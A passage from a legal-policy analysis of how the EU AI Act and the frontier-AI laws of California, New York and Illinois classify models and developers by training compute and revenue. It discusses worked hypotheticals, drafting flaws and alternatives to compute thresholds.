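- Firm B downloads A's model, trains it further with 3 × 10^25 operations and releases the result.
- Firm C trains its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It had revenue of $400 million in the preceding year.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk | not a frontier developer | same as California | same as California |
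| Firm B | probably a provider, with systemic-risk duties | probably not a frontier developer | same as California | unclear |
| Firm C | provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk | frontier developer, with lighter duties | same as California | same as California |

#### Firm A in the EU

A's model generates text and uses far more than 10^23 operations in training, so it meets the European Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose AI model. Its training compute is also eight times the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. A must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross that threshold. A could learn this before training begins, because the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute in advance.

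The open licence helps A very little. The AI Act normally exempts open-source providers from preparing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

A can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so this argument may become easier to make as other developers' models improve. But the Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, and it does not accept safeguards as a reason to escape classification. Safeguards did not exempt a model under Biden's order either. A's duties continue while the Commission decides.

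In the three states, A has no duties as a frontier developer because it used less than 10^26 operations. A lawyer who cleared the model under SB 53 would be badly wrong to assume that the similar European definition gives a similar answer.

#### Firm B in the EU

The AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself. The Commission's view is that this happens when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

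(8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 operations

B used 3 × 10^25, so it is probably a provider. Because A's model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's does too. B must therefore notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. B's technical documentation only has to cover the modification, and its copyright policy and training data summary only have to cover the data it added.

B might not know how much compute A used, because an open licence does not oblige A to publish the figure. If B cannot estimate it either, the Commission instead uses a cutoff of a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. B used well over that amount.

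The European Commission's *General FAQ* states the one-third rule more firmly than the guidelines do. It says companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. The guidelines call the figure indicative and require case-by-case assessment. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission's 30% tolerance for error makes B's case closer than the calculation suggests, because A's true figure could be as high as:

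1.3 × (8 × 10^25) = 1.04 × 10^26 operations

A third of 1.04 × 10^26 is about 3.5 × 10^25, which is more than B used. The same uncertainty matters to A in the United States, because 1.04 × 10^26 is just above the states' threshold. The state laws specify no margin for error, so an estimate that is precise enough for the Commission may be too rough for California.

#### Firm B in California and New York

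SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications together:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

B's version therefore appears to be a frontier model. This is open to some dispute, because the counting rule covers modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If "the developer" means whoever originally trained the model, B's work does not count and the total stays at 8 × 10^25. But the phrase more naturally means whoever made the modification, since the rule refers to a "preceding" model without requiring that the same developer made that model.

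It is harder to say whether B is a frontier developer, because the test is what "the person has used, or intends to use" and B itself used only 3 × 10^25 operations. California could argue that B used A's computation by starting from A's weights, and that the definition refers back to a counting rule that includes the original run. But this stretches the words, since using a product does not ordinarily mean using the resources that went into making it.

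B probably has the better argument. If so, a frontier model can exist in California without a frontier developer. The Department of Technology could recommend a fix in the review due by 1 January 2027, since it must assess the definition of "frontier developer", among others.

New York copied both provisions, so the same argument works there. But New York's definition of "person" also includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which SB 53's definition omits. If A and B had agreed from the start that A would do the initial training and B would finish the model, New York could treat them as one person that had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Downloading a public model without such an agreement would not normally count as acting in concert.

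#### Firm B in Illinois

Illinois defines "frontier model" and "person" the same way as New York, but its simpler definition of a frontier developer leaves out the words "the person has used". That definition covers anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model.

The state could argue that B trained a frontier model, that the model's total compute, including A's share, meets those specifications, and that courts often treat a change to borrowed wording as deliberate. B would reply that "using computing power" still describes what B itself used, and that the drafters were only clarifying a clumsy sentence. The text supports either reading, so a favourable opinion about California may not hold in Illinois.

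The practical argument for B's reading is strong. If inherited compute counted in full, a student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning an open model already above 10^26 operations could become a frontier developer, and a court would look for a way to avoid that. But under B's reading, nobody would have to report an incident, even though B may have made the model considerably more dangerous.

#### The Commission's rule compared

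The one-third rule falls between these two readings. It excludes the student but covers a firm that does a large share of the training. It can still leave a gap like California's. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second firm adds 2 × 10^24. The Commission includes the compute behind weights that a developer builds on, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the second firm added less than a third of the original amount, so it is not a provider under the indicative one-third criterion, and the first firm's model never crossed the threshold.

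The Commission has more ways to close the gap than the states do. It could find that the modification significantly changed the model's risks despite using little compute, or designate the model as having systemic risk.

A record of how much compute went into each stage of training, and who supplied it, is useful to companies across these laws because they can work out each law's total from it. A single figure for the finished model would be enough to tell whether B's version is above 10^26 operations, but not whether B is responsible for it.

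#### Firm C and the revenue test

For C, one legal analysis gives the right classification in all three states, as supporters of shared wording hope. C used more than 10^26 operations itself, so it is a frontier developer in each state. Its revenue is below $500 million, so it is not a large frontier developer in any of them.

C must file the transparency and incident reports expected of every frontier developer, and it must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need an Illinois audit or the disclosure statements that New York and Illinois require of large frontier developers. The main civil penalties in those two states apply only to large frontier developers, so C's duties there are harder to enforce.

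If C earns $700 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in all three states on 1 January 2028, because each law bases the classification on revenue in the preceding calendar year. Illinois would then require C to begin annual audits around the end of March, 90 days after it first qualifies.

In the EU, C has the Act's heaviest duties for model providers from the start, whatever its revenue, because its model is at 20 times the systemic-risk threshold. Revenue affects only the maximum fine, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For C, 3% would be $12 million, so the €15 million limit would apply.

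## Drafting flaws that were copied, and those that were repaired

The definitions in California, New York and Illinois share faults as well as wording. Some faults arose because drafters reused a phrase written for a different purpose, or copied a rule without the provision that made it work. Others arose because the technology is difficult to describe, and would have occurred even without copying.

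| Flaw | Where it began | Enacted laws that have it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Broad", "generality" and "wide range" undefined | Stanford's 2021 definition and the European Parliament's 2023 version | all three states; the EU, in similar words | the subject |
| AI model defined as a system | early SB 53, reusing the OECD's words | California, New York | copying |
| No full method for counting operations | SB 1047, which dropped the order's definitions | all three states | both |
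| 10^26 fixed until the legislature changes it | New York's first RAISE Act | all three states | copying |
| Distilled models left out | Executive Order 14110's compute trigger | all three states | in New York, copying |

### Vague words

None of the three state laws specifies how broad a data set must be or how wide the range of tasks must be. Bogen, in the SB 53 entry published by Lenhart and colleagues, calls these phrases "under-defined" and expects disputes over them. If the definition is misapplied, it will probably be to a very large but specialised model.

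Such disputes should be rare for now, because most of the duties apply only to models that also exceed 10^26 operations. In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute used for published models, searched for models above 10^25, a tenth of the state threshold. It found none in audio, biology or game-playing. The only specialised models on its list were three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3.

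A video generator may therefore well be the first hard case. Its developer could argue that a model producing only video is not "designed for generality of output", and a state could reply that video of any subject is general enough. The dispute would mainly decide whether the video model needs its own transparency report, since a company that can afford such a model probably has a chatbot that already makes it a frontier developer.

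The vague words matter more where a law uses "foundation model" without the threshold, as SB 53 does in its exclusion for information that is already public.

The AI Act's phrases are no more precise, but the European Commission has partly repaired them. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The guidelines also give examples of models that stay outside the definition even above 10^23, including ones that transcribe speech, sharpen images or generate music. Conversely, a model that doesn't meet the criteria can still be general-purpose. Adams points out in the handbook that the Commission can revise the guidelines far more easily than the EU can amend the Act.

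No American regulator has published anything similar. New York's AI office could do so for New York, because it has the power to make rules.

Any drafter would have had trouble with this wording. *Frontier AI Regulation* looked for something better in 2023 and found nothing fully satisfactory. Copying made the problem slightly worse because the American drafters left out the Parliament's explanation, in recital 60g, that its definition did not cover models trained for a limited set of applications.

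### A model defined as a system

SB 53 calls an AI model an "engineered or machine-based system". The OECD wrote this phrase to describe AI systems, and it did little harm in SB 1047, which used it to define artificial intelligence in general.

A chatbot might send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. If "model" means each set of trained weights, the developer counts the training compute of each set separately. If it means the whole product, the developer might have to add the compute together, and replacing a safety filter might create a new model that needs a new transparency report.

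On Bogen's narrower reading, SB 53 may not cover the routers, filters and other software around a model, or groups of small models that are more capable together. The law's counting rule supports this reading because it refers to "the original training run" in the singular. But a regulator who wanted to cover the whole product could point to the word "system".

Choosing the wrong level can make a remedy ineffective. Sun and colleagues give the example of Italy's data protection authority, which banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the collection of personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. By then the model might already have absorbed the data, and changing the service would not remove it.

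This is partly because drafters have few definitions of a model to copy. Sun and colleagues trace most regulatory and standards definitions to a few sources, chiefly the OECD's work and a standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They found few definitions of a model, and these often describe it only in relation to a system. Even the AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" without first defining an AI model.

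Still, this flaw is mostly the result of copying, because better wording was available. Biden's order had described a model as a component of an information system. Illinois avoided the mistake by leaving the term undefined. Two bills repaired the flaw, but Illinois did not enact SB 3444, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act dropped their June definition before introducing the bill.

### Operations without a counting method

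SB 53 made clear that a model's training compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York and Illinois copied this rule. All three laws leave other questions open.

#### Numerical precision

Chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer binary digits, and developers have used this heavily. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits lower-precision formats with an eightfold improvement in the power needed for a given amount of training compute. The state laws count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, which is simple enough to apply if the developer counts operations directly.

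The risk of error is greater when a developer estimates the total from its hardware. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A company trains a model in 8-bit arithmetic on 30,000 of these chips for five million seconds, or about 58 days, at 40% of their peak speed:

30,000 × (5 × 10^6) × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

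If a developer's engineers used the 16-bit speed by mistake, they would get 6 × 10^25 and conclude that the law did not apply. A stated method would make this mistake less likely.

The AI Act's threshold counts only floating-point operations, so a developer that did part of its training in integer arithmetic could argue for excluding that part in the EU. It could not make that argument in California, where the threshold uses the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

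#### Failed runs and experiments

A company's final training run is only part of the computing it does to develop a model. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for less than half of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Compute totals would be much higher under a law that counted every experiment than under one that counted only the final run.

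The Commission expressly excludes failed experiments. The state laws probably exclude them too, because an experiment is not "the original training run". An abandoned run is harder to classify. If a company abandons a run after 6 × 10^25 operations and starts again from scratch with 7 × 10^25, the final model is below the threshold if only the second run counts and above it if both do.

#### Synthetic data

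Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The Commission counts the compute used to generate such data if the data is not public, while the state laws do not mention this compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the possibility that the total should also include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote the data. The Commission rejected this approach, under which any small model trained on a frontier model's answers would exceed 10^26.

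#### Computation at use

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use much more computation per question than earlier chatbots did. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating this computation, finds that no existing threshold counts it. The paper suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

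The hundredfold difference is best taken as an illustration of a real trend. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. These figures combine the effects of computation during use and of the extra reinforcement learning that reasoning models receive, which SB 53 does count.

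Counting the computation used to run a model toward the threshold would be difficult, because the amount depends on what each customer asks and how long the model may run for each answer. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

Copying explains only some of these omissions. SB 1047's drafters took the order's numerical threshold but dropped its definitions of an operation, and later drafters did not restore them. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal showed that a few lines could settle some questions about how to count operations, such as whether a combined multiplication and addition counts as two. Any drafter would have struggled to account for synthetic data and the computation done when a model is used, because both became much more important after 2023. Epoch AI notes that when the EU was drafting the AI Act, the initial stage of training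 (pre-training) accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute.

### How many models exceed the threshold

Outsiders cannot say exactly how many models exceed 10^26 operations, because many developers do not publish how much compute they used for training. In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 and estimated that two of them, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. Its later table, which includes models released up to June 2026, lists Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 as above 10^26, but has no compute estimate for Opus 4 or for most of the leading models of 2026.

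GPT-4.5 crossed the 10^26 threshold because Epoch's estimate rose almost sixfold, from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26. Epoch labels the new figure "likely" (accurate to within a factor of ten) and its estimate for Grok 4 "speculative" (accurate to within a factor of 30). With margins that wide, none of the three models in the later table is certain to be above 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its estimates for 2027 ranged from 10 to 80, depending on investment and on how many companies train very large models.

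The later table is more informative about the relation between compute and capability:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores about the same as GPT-5 and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, with roughly a fortieth of GPT-4.5's estimated compute. Even if Epoch's compute estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is ten times too low, the model is still just under 10^26 operations. The central estimate also puts it below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The score measures general ability rather than danger, but lawmakers were using compute to approximate general ability.

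Counting later training does not solve the problem, as GPT-5 shows. OpenAI focused on training a smaller model more intensively after pre-training. Epoch estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, so a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match an earlier one with $200 million and $2 million. SB 53 would count both stages, but the total would still be much lower.

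Epoch expected this dip to be temporary and thought OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If leading developers return to larger training runs, the threshold will keep covering the newest flagship models, but it will be worse at covering the smaller models that match them a year or so later.

### A provisional number that became permanent

The order's figure of 10^26 was provisional. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026), a critique of compute thresholds by two lawyers at Cravath, also emphasises this. New York's first act fixed the figure in statute, and in all three states today only the legislature can change it.

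The risk is that a fixed number comes to represent a different level of capability as training methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which otherwise praises SB 53's limited scope, says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency would have increased by a factor of about 5.2 in the 38 months from the order's signing to December 2026:

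10^26 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with that amount today would match one trained with 10^26 in October 2023, but would be well below the threshold.

This is an argument for lowering the threshold, but the growth of training runs is a reason to raise it, because a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

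Which argument is better depends on the purpose of the law. A threshold meant to cover a few leading companies should rise with the size of the largest training runs, while one meant to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon should fall as such models become cheaper to train. The state laws have both aims, since they regulate only the frontier but cite catastrophic risk as the reason. The FRONTIER Act would have resolved this conflict in favour of the first aim by letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

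Federal drafters who did not need to match California chose different compute thresholds. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule, in effect since January 2025, that restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. It prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological, and requires notification of others above 10^23. Biden's order also set a lower threshold for biological models, but the states did not copy it.

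The states also left out the order's separate description of dangerous abilities, so SB 53 and the laws based on it have no capability test that would cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

Copying is therefore the main cause of this flaw, though keeping the federal arrangement would not have guaranteed a better number. The Commerce Department had almost a year to reconsider the figure, and in September 2024 it proposed keeping 10^26.

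### Distilled models

When New York adopted California's definitions, it lost its rule covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn saw the rule as a sign that regulators were catching up with new training methods, and reported that a similar Arizona bill, HB 4098, also included it.

The loss affects how companies can release models. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it for internal use, and sells a smaller model distilled from it with 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the smaller model would cost about $14 million to train. It would have been a frontier model under New York's first act. Under the amended act and SB 53 it is not, so the company can release it without a transparency report. If the company had enough revenue, it would still need a safety framework because of the larger model.

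New York's original rule applied only if the larger model was itself a frontier model. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models that it had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. According to Epoch AI's table, R1 took only about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, so the rule would not have applied to those versions. The state would also have had difficulty proving that a company had secretly trained on a competitor's answers, and the company would have been unlikely to admit it.

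The rule would have worked best for large companies' distilled versions of their own models, since the company knows exactly how it made them. These versions are important because they are faster and cheaper to run, and so suit products with many users.

New York dropped the rule to align its law with California's, but alignment did not require this. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its disclosure statements, neither of which California has, and it could have kept an extra category of models in the same way. The definitions would then have been less uniform, and a company could no longer have assumed that a model outside SB 53 was also outside the RAISE Act. To preserve that assumption, New York gave up a rule that addressed a known gap. California and Illinois never had such a rule.

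Nobody has fully repaired the omission. The Commission's guidelines raise a distilled model's compute total only a little, because they leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The FRONTIER Act would have extended emergency orders to some distilled models without classifying them as frontier models.

### The defence of compute thresholds

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a company can apply it before training begins. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that some duties are of little use if they take effect late. For instance, a company cannot be expected to follow rules on handling training data if it learns only after the model is on the market that those rules apply.

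A numerical threshold is also predictable. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute as a measure of risk, but they accept the need for a clear rule because a test with several qualitative parts would create uncertainty and discourage innovation. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that policymakers settled on compute because it made AI "administratively legible", or easy for officials to see and count. The article presents this as a criticism, but officials do need a law they can apply.

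Bommasani and colleagues add that outsiders such as data-centre operators may be able to check a developer's compute. They cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, so very few complied. Nobody outside a company can easily check what it "designed" a model to do, so a compute threshold is easier to verify than the wording around it. This advantage is mostly theoretical so far, because existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

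Supporters also say that a threshold need not measure danger precisely if it only decides which models get a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends using thresholds to trigger scrutiny such as reporting and evaluations. This argument fits SB 53 reasonably well because the law mainly requires developers to publish and report information, so a harmless model above the threshold only creates some paperwork. The argument does not address dangerous models below the threshold, which get no closer look. Anthropic acknowledged this when it endorsed SB 53, calling 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" while warning that the law might miss some powerful models.

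Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that thresholds also change what companies build. Developers might stop training just below the limit and release models that are more prone to error, or favour designs that need less compute only because of the law. This seems unlikely to affect the leading companies much while crossing the threshold mainly requires disclosure, because losing customers over a worse model would hurt them more than disclosing would. It could become a serious problem if lawmakers attached heavier duties to the same threshold.

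California reviews its definitions every year and can correct them, which is the remaining argument in their defence, but the reviewing department only makes recommendations. Reason Foundation doubts that the department can persuade the legislature each time the number needs changing. The review also omits the term "foundation model", so it offers no regular opportunity to clarify that term's vague wording.

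### Alternatives to compute

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds into four groups:

- features of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of making the model, which includes training compute;
- features of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws;
- the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users.

Tests of dangerous abilities fit the purpose of the state laws most closely, but it is hard to agree on tests that everyone trusts, and a company would learn the result only after training. Counting users suits a law concerned with widespread dependence on a model, but the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it.

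Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only test and may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. The AI Act comes closer to this than the state laws do. Besides training compute, the Commission can consider capability tests, the size of the training data and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models below the threshold.

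Another possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln p) ÷ N)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text rather than how much compute was used to train it, so better algorithms would not make it obsolete as they do a compute threshold. A small model that predicted text as well as a large one would get the same score.

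But perplexity would not reflect some gains in ability. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could improve its model while keeping the model's perplexity above a legal limit.

Before putting perplexity in a statute, a legislature would also need to choose a standard text that no developer had trained on. It would need a common unit of measurement too, because models divide text into tokens differently. A developer could forecast its model's score but could not confirm it until the model existed, so lawmakers would probably still want a compute threshold for any duty that begins before training.
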